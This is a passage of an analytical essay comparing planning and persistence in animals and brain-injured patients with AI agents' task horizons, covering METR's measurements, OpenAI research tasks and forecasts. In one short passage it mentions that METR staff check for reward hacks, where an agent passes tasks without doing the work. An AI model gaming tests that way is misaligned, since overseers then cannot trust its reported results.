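Lind's simulations produce choices that look planned from a mechanism that cannot plan, so success on a planning test does not show how an animal or agent chose. Evidence that it learned from reward does not rule out planning either, because the Sokoban network learned from reward and acquired the ability to plan. Learning is a way of acquiring an ability, while planning is a way of choosing, and learning can produce planning. Animal researchers who ask whether a raven was planning "or" learning may therefore be offering a false choice. They can test whether the raven uses anything more than its stored values when it chooses.

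The most useful tests change something after training, so that stored values and a plan recommend different acts. The table gives four examples.

| Change before the choice | An animal using stored values | An animal using a plan |
|---|---|---|
| The food becomes repellent, but the animal learns this away from the apparatus | Takes the tool | Leaves the tool |
| An experimenter destroys the apparatus while the animal watches | Takes the tool | Takes a small piece of food instead |
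| The animal already has the one tool it needs | Takes a second tool | Takes something else |
| A new wall blocks the usual route, and the animal sees it before setting out elsewhere | Sets out on the usual route and has to learn again at the wall | Sets out on the detour |

Lind's equations show how much the predictions for the first test can differ. In the earlier example, after the animal has taken and used the tool twice, taking the tool is worth 5.5 and the apparatus 7.75. If the food then loses all its value, the equations do not immediately lower the value of taking the tool, so the animal takes it as readily as before. That value then rises to about 6.6, because the apparatus still seems valuable when the animal reaches it. The apparatus loses value only after the animal has used the tool and found the food worthless, and taking the tool loses some value only on the next trial. An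 animal that represents what the tool leads to should refuse it the first time.

The experimenter has to either look at that first choice or give no rewards during the test, because further experience would teach both animals the same thing. Lind recommends testing without reward for this reason. Passing would still not prove long-range foresight, because Bouton's rats passed a similar test with only seconds between act and food. A test of planning for later would have to combine the change in value with a delay between taking the tool and using it.

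Redshaw suggested destroying the apparatus in the raven experiments, and the crow researchers proposed much the same for their own birds. This would leave the tool and the food as attractive as ever and change only the animal's prospects of using the tool to get the food. However, an animal might also avoid the tool because the destruction frightened it. Offering a tool that works on a different, intact apparatus would help to check for this.

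New obstacles are easier to arrange for artificial agents than for animals. Bush and colleagues give examples of the Sokoban network forming plans on boards where walls appear or disappear, and on boards with more boxes than in training. In ForageWorld, a researcher could wall off a patch that the agent remembers, let the agent see the wall, and check whether its next trip starts towards the detour. Even if it does, an agent trained in thousands of arenas might have learned a rule for getting round walls without planning, so it would also be worth altering the agent's internal signal for its future position to see whether it changes course.

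Scientists disagree about how insects navigate, and Simmons-Edler and colleagues suggest looking for similar signals of future position in insect brains. Finding such a signal would leave the same doubt as in ForageWorld about whether it guides behaviour. To resolve it, researchers would also have to change the signal and send the insect somewhere else, which they can seldom do in animals.

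## Whether persistence and abstract reasoning come apart in animals and people

Even if we proved that ravens or jays plan, we would not know how long-term planning relates to reasoning. Squirrels and nutcrackers seem to show that persistence and abstract reasoning are separable, but "separable" has three meanings, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others.

1. Separable in occurrence: an animal or person can have one ability and lack the other.
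2. Separable in mechanism: the two abilities depend on different processes.
3. Separable in cost: a system can gain one ability without also having to develop what the other requires.

Speech and reading, for example, are separable in some ways but not in others. Many people speak fluently but can't read. A stroke can destroy someone's reading and leave their speech intact, which suggests that the two rely on at least partly separate mechanisms. But speech makes reading easier to learn for most children, who match letters to a language they already speak. A child with no language at all would find learning to read far harder.

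A forecast that long-horizon agency will arrive soon depends on persistence being easy to add to a system that already reasons well.

### What a dissociation can prove

Much of the evidence about mechanism comes from dissociations, cases in which one ability is present and another absent. In a single dissociation, a patient fails one kind of task and does normally on another. The failed task may just demand more of a mechanism that both tasks share, so a single dissociation doesn't show that they use different ones. Similarly, a car with a weak battery can play its radio but not start, because the starter needs more current from the same battery.

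A double dissociation adds a case with the opposite pattern, such as a car that starts but whose radio doesn't work. A weak battery can't explain both failures, so the starter and the radio must each depend on some part that the other doesn't use. But they still share the battery, so a double dissociation shows only that two abilities are partly distinct.

Dissociations reveal much less about how hard it is to develop one ability without the other. A person may need an ability to learn a skill but not to keep using it. Davies and Clayton describe Clive Wearing, a musician who lost his hippocampus to a viral infection and forgets events within seconds, but can still play the organ and conduct a choir. He learned to do both while his memory for events still worked, so his case doesn't show how hard it would be to train a musician who had never had such a memory.

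It is also hard to be sure that an animal lacks an ability. Boyle and Brown (2024), in *Why might animals remember?*, give the example of gibbons, which did worse than other apes when they had to pick up a stick to drag food towards them, and seemed not to understand the problem. But gibbons live in trees, and their hands are badly shaped for picking things up off the ground. When the experimenters put the objects at shoulder height, the gibbons did as well as the other apes.

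Boyle and Brown also warn that different species may do the same thing by different means. The example of squirrels can show that an animal can provide for winter without human-level reasoning, but not that people do so without reasoning.

### Waiting and intelligence in chimpanzees, jays and cuttlefish

Most experiments on persistence in animals last only minutes. They test delay of gratification, passing up a reward now to get a better one later. One version, the hybrid delay task, separates choosing to wait from actually waiting. Keupp, Grueneisen and colleagues (2021), in *Relationship between Delay Discounting and Risk Preference*, gave this task to 23 chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda.

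1. The chimpanzee chose between 4 pieces of food at once and 12 pieces that would arrive slowly.
2. If it chose the 12, the experimenter put them within its reach one at a time, every 3 seconds in one condition and every 10 in the other.
3. The chimpanzee could start eating at any moment, but then no more pieces came.

The chimpanzees chose the larger reward about equally often whether the pieces of food came at short intervals (78% of the time) or long ones (72%). But they were worse at waiting for it when the intervals were long. They collected an average of 8.1 pieces, compared with 9.5 at short intervals, and more often gave up with four or fewer, which they could have had without waiting. Over the later sessions with long intervals, they chose the larger reward less often, perhaps because they had learned how long they could hold out.

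*Self-control in crows, parrots and nonhuman primates* reports that 18 capuchin monkeys often chose a delayed reward and then failed to wait for it, though they improved with experience.

Beran and Hopkins (2018), in *Self-Control in Chimpanzees Relates to General Intelligence*, gave 40 chimpanzees the same kind of task, along with a set of tests that included judging quantities and following another's gaze. None of these tests measured self-control directly. The chimpanzees' overall test scores were more closely related to how well they waited once they had chosen to wait than to how often they made that choice. Sticking with the choice is the part of the task that most resembles persistence, so this is some evidence against a clean separation between persistence and general ability.

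The link between persistence and abstract reasoning looks even stronger in Eurasian jays. In *Waiting for a better possibility*, Schnell, Boeckle and Clayton (2022) let ten jays take bread or cheese immediately or wait up to 320 seconds for a drawer to release a mealworm. The birds took the bread or cheese sooner when they could see the mealworm but had learned that they would never get it, so they were not waiting merely out of habit. The birds' longest waits ranged from 20 to 320 seconds.

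The jays also took five tests of spatial memory, learning and the understanding that hidden objects still exist. The rank correlation between waiting and test performance was 0.956 when the alternative was a bird's second-favourite food. If there were no ties, this would mean that the jay that waited longer also did better on the tests in 44 of the 45 possible pairs. The correlation was 0.722 when the alternative was the third-favourite food.

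Those correlations are very high for animal behaviour. A single factor also accounted for 93.4% of the variation across the five tests. Schnell and colleagues interpret this factor as general intelligence, but the study tested only ten birds and always used food as the reward, so the factor could also be something like how calm or motivated each bird was in the laboratory.

Alexandra Schnell had earlier led a similar study of cuttlefish, *Cuttlefish exert self-control in a delay of gratification task* (2021). The longest each animal waited for better food ranged from 50 to 130 seconds. Those that waited longer were also better at learning which of two stimuli brought a reward, and at relearning when the experimenters switched them. Cuttlefish are molluscs, only distantly related to vertebrates, so if the link is real, it probably evolved more than once. That would suggest that patience and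 learning ability tend to come together. But Smithsonian Magazine reports that Schnell tested only six animals, and the University of Cambridge's *Cuttlefish show their intelligence by snubbing sub-standard snacks* adds that two more refused to take part. With six animals, a correlation has to be above about 0.8 to be statistically significant.

Animals may not have a single general intelligence either. *Individual Differences in Great Ape Cognition Across Time and Domains* reports on 48 great apes that did six tasks in ten sessions over a year and a half. Apes that did well on one nonsocial task tended to do well on others, but their results on social tasks did not correlate with their results on any other task, social or nonsocial. An overall score that combines tasks about quantities with gaze following, like the one Beran and Hopkins used, may therefore mix unrelated abilities.

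Research on self-control has the same problem. In one large project, researchers tested whether 567 animals from 36 species could hold back a habitual response. In one task, the animal learned to find food in one place, watched the experimenter move it, and then had to avoid searching the old place. The species with the largest brains did best. Michael Beran objected in *The comparative science of "self-control"* that the project had not shown how self-control evolved, because holding back a reach is different from giving up one reward for a better one.

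The 2025 reanalysis *Self-control has a social role in primates* found that only monkeys and apes beat chance on the moved-food task, and concluded that self-control is unique to them. But the jays waited minutes for a mealworm. The reanalysis included very few bird species, so its result for birds is weak. The conflicting results also suggest that stopping a reach and waiting for food are different abilities.

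All these waits lasted less than six minutes, and most of the tests measured memory, learning or perception. The correlations are therefore evidence that short-term patience is associated with general learning ability, but much weaker evidence about whether an animal could pursue a goal for weeks without abstract reasoning.

### How much a monkey or an ape can hold in mind

Waiting for a mealworm is a single task, but a plan with several steps also requires working memory, the ability to hold information in mind and use it. The neurologist Richard Levy (2023), in *The prefrontal cortex*, cites a review that estimates chimpanzees' visual working memory at one to three items, no more than a five-year-old child's. Human adults can hold about six to eight. Some direct comparisons have found a smaller gap between chimpanzees and school-age children.

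Rhesus monkeys can learn a plan of three moves, but slowly. The monkey faces a tray with nine covered wells, three of which hold food, and the food is in different wells on each trial. It has to visit the three in turn without going back to one it has already emptied, and it waits ten seconds between choices. Every monkey met the researchers' standard for learning the task, which was getting more than 90% of trials right for five days in a row, but this took more than three months of daily training.

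The monkeys trained for months to carry out a plan that lasts under a minute, while a squirrel fills its winter store without training, one short burial at a time. How hard a task is for these animals seems to depend more on the number of interdependent steps than on how long they take.

Levy connects the difference between humans and other primates to the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the brain's outer layer. One early estimate puts it at 29% of the surface of the human cortex, 17% of the chimpanzee's and 11.5% of the rhesus monkey's, though a newer analysis suggests a smaller difference between humans and chimpanzees. Levy associates the growth of its foremost part with three related changes: a larger working memory, a greater ability to connect things far apart in time or meaning, and a greater capacity for abstraction.

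If Levy is right, some of the abilities people need for long projects developed along with abstract reasoning, in the same part of the brain. That offers little support for the idea that evolution could have produced human-style persistence without abstract reasoning. It doesn't prove that the two share a mechanism, though, since one region can do several jobs.

### People who reason well but can't organise their errands

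Brain injuries provide the clearest evidence that someone can reason well and still fail to pursue a goal. Schneider and Koenigs (2017) describe a man known as EVR, who had been prudent and responsible at home and at work. When he was 35, surgery to remove a brain tumour damaged the lower middle part of his prefrontal cortex on both sides. Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio, who published the case in 1985, found that he still scored well above average on intelligence tests. But he could not keep a job, went bankrupt, and might take hours to decide where to have dinner.

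EVR's troubles could have had many causes, including poor judgement about people. Tim Shallice and Paul Burgess tested something narrower in *Deficits in strategy application following frontal lobe damage in man* (1991). Their three patients had head injuries involving the prefrontal cortex. All three scored well on tests of perception, language and intelligence, and two also did well on various other tests for frontal damage.

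Shallice and Burgess then gave the patients two open-ended tests lasting 15 to 30 minutes. In one, they had to divide their time among six simple tasks. In the other, they had to run errands in a shopping street while following a few rules. Each part was easy, but all three patients had severe difficulty with both tests. They typically spent too long on one task instead of moving on to another.

The researchers ruled out poor memory and lack of motivation. They concluded that the patients could form an intention but could not bring it back to mind after a delay unless something in front of them prompted it. Someone with this problem might remember to post a letter when passing a postbox but forget to make a phone call at three o'clock.

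Such patients have puzzled neurologists for decades because an ordinary assessment can miss their problem. The neurologist Mesulam described patients with frontal damage who performed normally on tests in the consulting room but were markedly handicapped outside it, which Burgess, Alderman and colleagues call "Mesulam's mystery". The tests may miss the difficulty because the examiner tells patients what to do next and when to stop.

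These cases show that a person can reason well and still be unable to organise half an hour of errands, though they don't show the reverse. They are weaker evidence that the two abilities depend on different mechanisms. There are only three patients, clear cases are rare, and researchers tend to publish the most striking ones. The errands might also need more of some resource that intelligence tests use too, so a shortage could impair the errands but not the test scores.

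Showing a double dissociation would also require people who have lost abstract reasoning but can still organise and pursue a long project. Levy's account of frontal injuries offers no clear example. Damage to the outer side of the prefrontal cortex tends to impair working memory, mental flexibility, abstraction and planning together. These abilities may share a mechanism, or the injuries may be large enough to affect several neighbouring areas. Levy does mention patients who can't stop themselves collecting things, sometimes in a well-planned way. But an urge to collect differs from a chosen goal, and these patients would be examples only if they also did badly at abstract reasoning.

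Frontal patients and nutcrackers do not together show a double dissociation between persistence and abstract reasoning, because the two cases involve different kinds of persistence. The patients can reason but have lost the ability to return to a goal when nothing prompts them. On Shallice and Burgess's account, they can still act on an intention when something does. Nutcrackers persist without reasoning at a human level, but cues could prompt everything they do, and the field studies do not show that they can return to a goal unprompted.

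### People who can't picture tomorrow

Damage to the hippocampus causes different problems, including the inability to imagine one's own future. *Memory, Imagination, and Predicting the Future* reports that H.M., perhaps the most famous amnesic patient, answered "whatever is beneficial" when asked what he would do the next day.

Kwan, Craver and colleagues (2015), in *Cueing the personal future to reduce discounting in intertemporal choice*, compared six amnesic people with 20 healthy ones on choices between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. The two groups' choices were indistinguishable. In a second version, participants were cued to imagine a particular event in their own lives around the time the later reward would arrive. Such cues make healthy people more willing to wait. They also changed the amnesic participants' choices, though these participants may have drawn on general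 facts about their lives instead of picturing the event.

A person can give weight to the future without being able to imagine being in it. The animals in the jay and ape experiments may likewise have made sensible choices about a later reward without imagining getting it.

Choosing between sums of money on paper differs from living through a delay. Patt, Hunsberger and colleagues (2023) tested seven amnesic patients and 16 healthy people on both in *The Hippocampus Contributes to Temporal Discounting*. The patients' verbal intelligence averaged 104, against a population average of 100, but six of the seven scored 60 or below on general memory.

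In the paper version, participants chose between some amount up to $100 now and $100 after a delay of between one day and ten years. The patients' choices were similar to those of the healthy participants. In the other version, participants could either see a photograph immediately, partly covered by thick black lines, or wait between 1 and 25 seconds to see all of it. As the delay grew, healthy participants increasingly settled for the partial view, while the patients kept choosing to wait.

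Patt and colleagues suggest that people can answer questions about money from general knowledge, but have to judge what a wait is worth from their experience of previous waits, which requires the hippocampus. The patients were less sensitive to delay than other people, and Patt and colleagues describe their choices as impaired. Lower sensitivity to delay is not obviously worse in this task, because the experimenters had equalised the length of the session, so waiting did not make it longer, and a participant who always waited saw the best pictures. It could be a problem in a long project, where someone has to notice when waiting is no longer worthwhile.

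The study was also too small to reliably detect differences of less than about 1.3 standard deviations, so it could have missed a moderate difference on the money questions.

Patients with hippocampal damage and patients with damage like EVR's can fail the same test for different reasons. In the Iowa Gambling Test, people draw cards from several decks and have to learn which pay best in the long run. According to *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, neither group develops the normal preference for the good decks. The frontal patients tend to choose decks with big wins and big risks, as if reacting to the latest reward. The hippocampal patients show no preference for any deck, apparently because they never learn which is which. So a low score on a long task doesn't show which ability is missing.

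### What a month-long project needs

"Persistence" covers several abilities that can fail separately. Suppose someone has a month to move a small museum into a new building. She has to wait to move the paintings until the new air conditioning has run properly for a week. She has to remember to ring the insurer on Thursday without a reminder. She has to put steps in order, with shelves before boxes. And she has to revise the plan when she finds that the lift is too small for the largest display case.

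The capuchins failed to wait even after choosing to. Shallice and Burgess's patients failed to return to an intention, although they understood the tasks and wanted to do them. The monkeys could put three steps in order but needed months of practice. These are different failures, and success at one part of planning is weak evidence of success at the others, so a jay that can wait five minutes may be no better than a pigeon at revising a plan.

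Persistence and abstract reasoning are also hardest to separate when someone is revising a plan. To deal with the lift, the museum manager has to work out which later steps depended on it. She may need a crane, the crane may need a permit to block the road, and the permit may delay the opening. Dependence between steps is an abstract relation, because it holds for lifts and permits as much as for shelves. If she couldn't reason about it, she would keep working on a plan that could no longer succeed. The project could also fail if she reasoned brilliantly but forgot the insurer.

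The evidence therefore supports the view that persistence and abstract reasoning can occur separately, but the persistence seen in animals is of a kind that cues and instincts could sustain, and the people in question can reason but cannot organise a longer task. The evidence only partly supports the view that the two depend on separate mechanisms. Intelligence tests probably miss some of what the errands require, but the studies of chimpanzees and jays suggest that persistence and general ability have something in common, and there is no evidence of the opposite case, an ability to organise a longer task without abstract reasoning.

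Neither the animals nor the patients show that the resources needed to develop persistence are separate from those needed to develop abstract reasoning. Every patient developed both together over a normal childhood and lost one of them as an adult. Some parts of persistence may still be easy to supply. If Shallice and Burgess are right about what their patients lacked, an alarm that rang at the right moment should help those patients a good deal, though it would not help the museum manager work out what to do about the lift.

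AI systems that reason well but fail at long tasks would be another example of abstract reasoning occurring without persistence. Unlike the patients, these systems acquired strong reasoning first, so how quickly developers extend the tasks these systems can finish is more direct evidence of how hard it is to add persistence to strong reasoning.

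## How long AI systems can work towards a goal

Arguments about how quickly AI systems are taking on longer tasks rely mostly on METR's time horizons.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first measures how long people take to complete its tasks. The suite it used until November 2026 has 228 tasks, mostly in software, which take a skilled person up to about 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, explain that about four engineers typically attempt each task. METR leaves out failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the other times, so a task that two people finished in 4 and 9 hours counts as a 6-hour task. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid timing, for instance because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate.

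To test an AI system, METR combines a model with a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and lets it take one step after another. METR adjusts this agent on a small practice set, then has it attempt each task six times. A program marks every run as a success or a failure, and staff look for reward hacks, where the agent passed without doing the work.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

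p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and the positive number β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies an equivalent formula to maths puzzles.

If h is 40 hours and β is 1, chosen here for simple arithmetic, an agent would succeed on 80% of 10-hour tasks, 50% of 40-hour tasks and 20% of 160-hour tasks. It would therefore fail at many tasks much shorter than its horizon and finish some much longer ones.

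A 40-hour horizon also doesn't mean the agent runs for 40 hours. Agents are usually faster than people, partly because they can often write a piece of code in one go and have less to look up. METR researcher Joel Becker suggested in a talk for AI Engineer that one can treat a model's working time as roughly zero, since agents that succeed mostly do so early in a run. But an agent can also run for longer than the work would take a person. For example, an agent that checks every ten minutes whether a computer job has crashed can run for 40 hours, though each check might take a person only a minute.

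### A horizon of about a work week

By early 2026 METR's tasks were becoming too easy to measure the best systems reliably. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, described the problem in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Only 19 of the tasks took people longer than 8 hours, and the model solved 14 of those at least some of the time. METR now warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

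Longer tasks are expensive to calibrate. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist time and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 20, 2026) updates METR's measurements to include much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. That rate roughly fits earlier measurements. Cotra puts the longest measured horizon in January at about five hours, and three doublings in ten months would bring it to 40 hours. But the work-week figure depends heavily on how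 long people would take to do the new tasks, and most of those times are estimates.

The update also included tasks that need judgement, and models did worse on these. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff did not consider any of the results useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) adds that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached what METR calls "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, up from "clearly below the bar" a year before.

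The weakness probably comes partly from how developers train these models. Reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward, works well when a program can check an answer at once, as in coding and maths. It is harder to use when success is vague or slow to confirm, as when choosing a research direction. This matters more for month-long projects than hour-long ones, because longer projects contain more decisions whose results come late. An agent could have a long horizon on tasks with quick tests and still make these decisions poorly.

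METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. In an October 2026 paper, Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed results for 26 AI systems without this assumption and found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. A system that can do 3-minute tasks therefore needs little improvement to do 30-minute ones, but much more to get from 30 minutes to 5 hours, which is also a tenfold increase.

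They don't dispute the exponential growth, and outside that flat stretch METR's assumption is close to correct. More important for month-long work, they point out that tasks beyond 30 hours need not follow the same line. If there is another flat stretch between a week and a month, AI systems will manage month-long tasks soon after week-long ones. A steep stretch there would fit Ngo's view that coherence over time is very hard.

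Cotra gives a reason to expect something like a flat stretch. Debugging a single failing test is nearly impossible to divide among several people, but a month-long software project is much easier to divide, and people usually do so. Cotra suggests that most very long projects may be bundles of tasks lasting a few weeks each. If so, agents that can reliably do 80 hours of work could make progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing and others carrying out the tasks.

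Cotra doubts this will fully work, because people on a project benefit from understanding all of it. Dividing a six-month project cleanly enough for workers without that understanding might itself take two months.

### Research tasks inside OpenAI

METR's tasks have clear criteria for success, but OpenAI has published figures on the less clearly defined tasks that its own researchers give to agents. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success on nearly half of these tasks implies a 50% horizon of about three hours, less than a tenth of the work-week horizon in METR's update.

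Performance varies widely around this average, depending on the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs trained models. Watching a training run may take a long time, but the checks probably don't depend on one another much, so in that respect the work is more like a squirrel burying food than like debugging.

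*Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier OpenAI report with the same main title, published in September, shows how much the result depends on human help. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. Another AI agent judged whether each task had succeeded, and the analysis left out unclear cases. In the same report, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That is compatible with a three-hour horizon, because an AI can do some tasks of a given length without being able to do half of them unaided.

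The writer and investor Ramez Naam thinks these figures undermine the most influential forecasts. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons at 80% success on real work inside the companies with Naam's estimates for the same models from benchmarks. On real work, the horizons are about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes at Google. The benchmark estimates are roughly nine and six hours, or 33 and 41 times longer. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

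Naam's essay lists three objections to this comparison. One is that Naam estimated the benchmark figures from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rather than taking them directly from METR's tasks, so an error in the conversion would change the gap. Another is that Anthropic, which has not published comparable data, may be far ahead of the other two companies, though it would have to be very far ahead to close a gap of this size.

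The objection about impossible tasks is stronger. Suppose that 15% of the tasks researchers hand over are impossible, perhaps because the necessary data don't exist. To succeed at 80% of all tasks, an agent must then succeed at 94% of the possible ones. If β is 1, it would reach 80% on possible tasks a quarter as long as its 50% horizon, but 94% only on those a sixteenth as long. The impossible tasks would therefore reduce the agent's measured 80% horizon by 75%, but its measured 50% horizon by only 30%.

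This could explain a factor of four, but Naam's gap is 33-fold. The rest probably has more to do with the difference between tidy tasks and ordinary work. METR has also found that its agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged their work as a whole than when automatic tests scored it. METR reported in its *Notes* in March 2026 that software maintainers would not have accepted roughly half of the code changes that passed a benchmark's tests. METR's contractors also come to each task as a new employee would, so someone who knows the project might finish in much less time than METR records.

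Naam is therefore right that METR's horizon does not apply directly to a company's daily work. The claim of slow growth is weaker at 50% success. If β is 1, a rise from 23% to 46% success on tasks of the same length means the 50% horizon nearly tripled between March and the autumn, doubling about every five months. The real improvement may be larger, since OpenAI says its researchers now give agents higher-level tasks.

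### Why long tasks fail

A simple explanation is that an agent has the same small chance of a fatal mistake in every hour's worth of work. Its chance of success would then halve with each additional h hours:

p(t) = 2^(−t/h)

With a 40-hour horizon, this agent would succeed on only about 6% of 160-hour tasks, compared with 20% on the logistic curve above. If real agents follow the logistic curve, their hourly risk of failure seems to fall as tasks get longer. An agent that gets through the early hours may have found an approach that works, making it less likely to fail later.

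The average failure rate could also fall over time without any agent becoming more reliable. If half of all tasks carry a 2% risk of failure per hour and the other half carry a 20% risk, the average risk starts at 11%. After ten hours, most runs on the harder tasks have failed, so the average hourly risk among the remaining runs is about 4%.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) examines this problem using METR's public records. METR records whether an agent finished a task, so its curve compares the final results of many different tasks. Reading the curve as the course of a single task means assuming that the first two hours of an eight-hour task go the same way as a two-hour task. The paper found that this assumption failed in a controlled test. METR's curve therefore can't show whether agents gradually lose track of their goal.

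METR looked at repeated runs on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, close to the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5. An agent using that model always succeeded at about a third of the tasks, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Across all the systems they studied, Nguyen and Fithian found that the runs in 83% of the sets either all succeeded or all failed. If the runs were independent, that would have happened in about 60% of the sets.

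If agents mostly failed through random lapses, the same agent would often pass a task on one attempt and fail it on another. The consistency of their results suggests instead that some tasks require something the agent can't do. But a memory problem could also cause consistent failure, for example if the agent ran out of room for its notes at the same point in every attempt.

An experimenter can separate these causes by supplying one ability and seeing whether the failure disappears. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha, Arun and colleagues gave language models the plan and all the information they needed, so the models only had to carry out the steps. On each turn, the model looked up some numbers and added them to a running total. Some models that were almost perfect on a single step still made mistakes over many steps, so a failure on a long task need not come from bad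 planning or a lack of knowledge.

They also found that models made more errors when the record of the conversation already contained errors. Larger models still had this problem, but models trained to reason at length before answering did not. Training meant to improve reasoning thus also improved a simple kind of persistence, which is some evidence that the two are not fully separate in these systems.

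OpenAI's and METR's results suggest that weak reasoning and judgement also cause many failures in real work. Agents do well at watching a training run and badly at complex coding, even when it takes a person only a few hours. But neither set of results separates errors of reasoning, memory and planning. A failed coding task might involve all three, for example if the agent forgot why it had rejected an approach, tried it again and then misread the result.

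### Projects that ran for days or weeks

In a few projects, AI agents have already worked towards a goal for weeks. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Its *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) reports that dozens of agents wrote the proof in 11 days under one researcher. In October, the company Axiom Math published a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which takes about 15,000 pages in its human version. Its *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that dozens of agents directed by its staff wrote the proof in 24 days and found errors in the published arguments.

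These projects clearly required a great deal of reasoning, but it is less clear what kept them on course. Mathematicians had already proved both theorems, so the agents had existing arguments to follow. The files of a formal proof also show which statements still lack a proof, so an agent that remembers nothing of the previous day can open them and find something useful to do. The proof checker rejects any invalid step.

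The scaffold and the proof checker therefore probably stored much of the goal. They can remind an agent of it, roughly as an alarm would remind Shallice and Burgess's patients, who could act on an intention if something prompted them. The people involved chose the theorem and may have redirected the agents many times. But one researcher could not have supervised every step of dozens of agents for 11 days, so the agents and their software must have worked unsupervised for long stretches.

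Researchers could test how much the model contributes by removing the other supports. They could run the same project for a week with no human messages, or remove the shared list of unfinished work. They could also make one part of the proof unnecessary halfway through the project, without marking it as such, and see whether the agents stop working on it. If the agents did stop, they would be tracking what the parts were for, not just working through a list.

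Software projects show a similar pattern. Cotra mentions agents that wrote a web browser and a C compiler, and others that ported a very large game. Each project would have taken a person weeks or months. In March, Cotra thought that agents already had horizons of more than 100 hours on such tasks, far above the 12 hours that METR had measured, because the tasks are extremely well specified. An agent can, for example, run test programs to check whether its compiler translates them correctly. Agents seem able to work longest when they can keep checking what remains to be done.

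People still provide most of the direction for AI agents at OpenAI. By mid-August 2026, its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. But high-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote, and people set priorities and judged which results to pursue. The agents do a lot of work towards goals that last for months, but a person usually connects one piece of that work to the next.

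### How earlier forecasts have fared

In 2023, Ngo guessed that AI systems would become coherent over several days in 2029 or 2030. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, expected progress to accelerate.

On METR's tasks, Ngo's guess was too pessimistic by about three years. Systems reached a work-week horizon, which is several days of human work, three and a half years after the guess. The proofs by Anthropic and Axiom also count against the guess, if one allows for the support the agents had. But a three-hour horizon on OpenAI's research tasks is well short of a multi-day AGI on Ngo's t-AGI scale, so Ngo could still be right by that standard.

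METR's first forecast was also too slow. In March 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months over six years. It forecast that if the trend continued for another two to four years, agents would be able to do a wide range of week-long tasks. On software tasks, agents reached this point in 20 months. Cotra first underestimated progress and then seems to have overestimated it. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with an 80% chance that the horizon would be below about 40 hours. In March, Cotra raised the guess to over 100 hours. The November figure of about 40 hours is between the two, though it is very uncertain.

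Kokotajlo's forecast of acceleration looks good so far, since the doubling time has fallen from about seven months to 3.6 months. There is also evidence that AI caused part of this change. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI speeds up the company's research. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities are now advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, and AI probably accounts for most of the increase.

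The interval around that estimate runs from about 1.3 to 3 times, so the acceleration could be modest. Outsiders can't check the estimate well, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Cotra, who did not see the redacted parts, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. That threshold requires progress to be twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI to be a plausible cause of the increase.

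Kokotajlo's more detailed forecast is harder to score. In *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario he co-wrote, AI research speeds up sharply. Mowshowitz considers METR's finding several months ahead of that scenario. Naam calculates that the scenario overstates the length of real tasks that AI can do by a factor of more than 100. Both can be correct, because Mowshowitz's judgement concerns the speed of research and Naam's concerns how reliably agents do the tasks people give them. Kokotajlo did better than Ngo on the narrower question of whether progress would speed up.

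### When the horizon might reach a month

If a horizon starts at h hours and doubles every d months, the time until it reaches METR's 167-hour work month is

months = d × log₂(167/h)

Going from 40 hours to a month takes about 2.1 doublings, or a little over seven months at 3.6 months per doubling. The table starts from November 2026 and applies two rates to three starting points. The dates illustrate what the assumptions imply and are not forecasts.

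| Starting horizon | Doublings to 167 hours | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours: METR's tasks, 50% success | 2.1 | Mid-2027 | Early 2028 |
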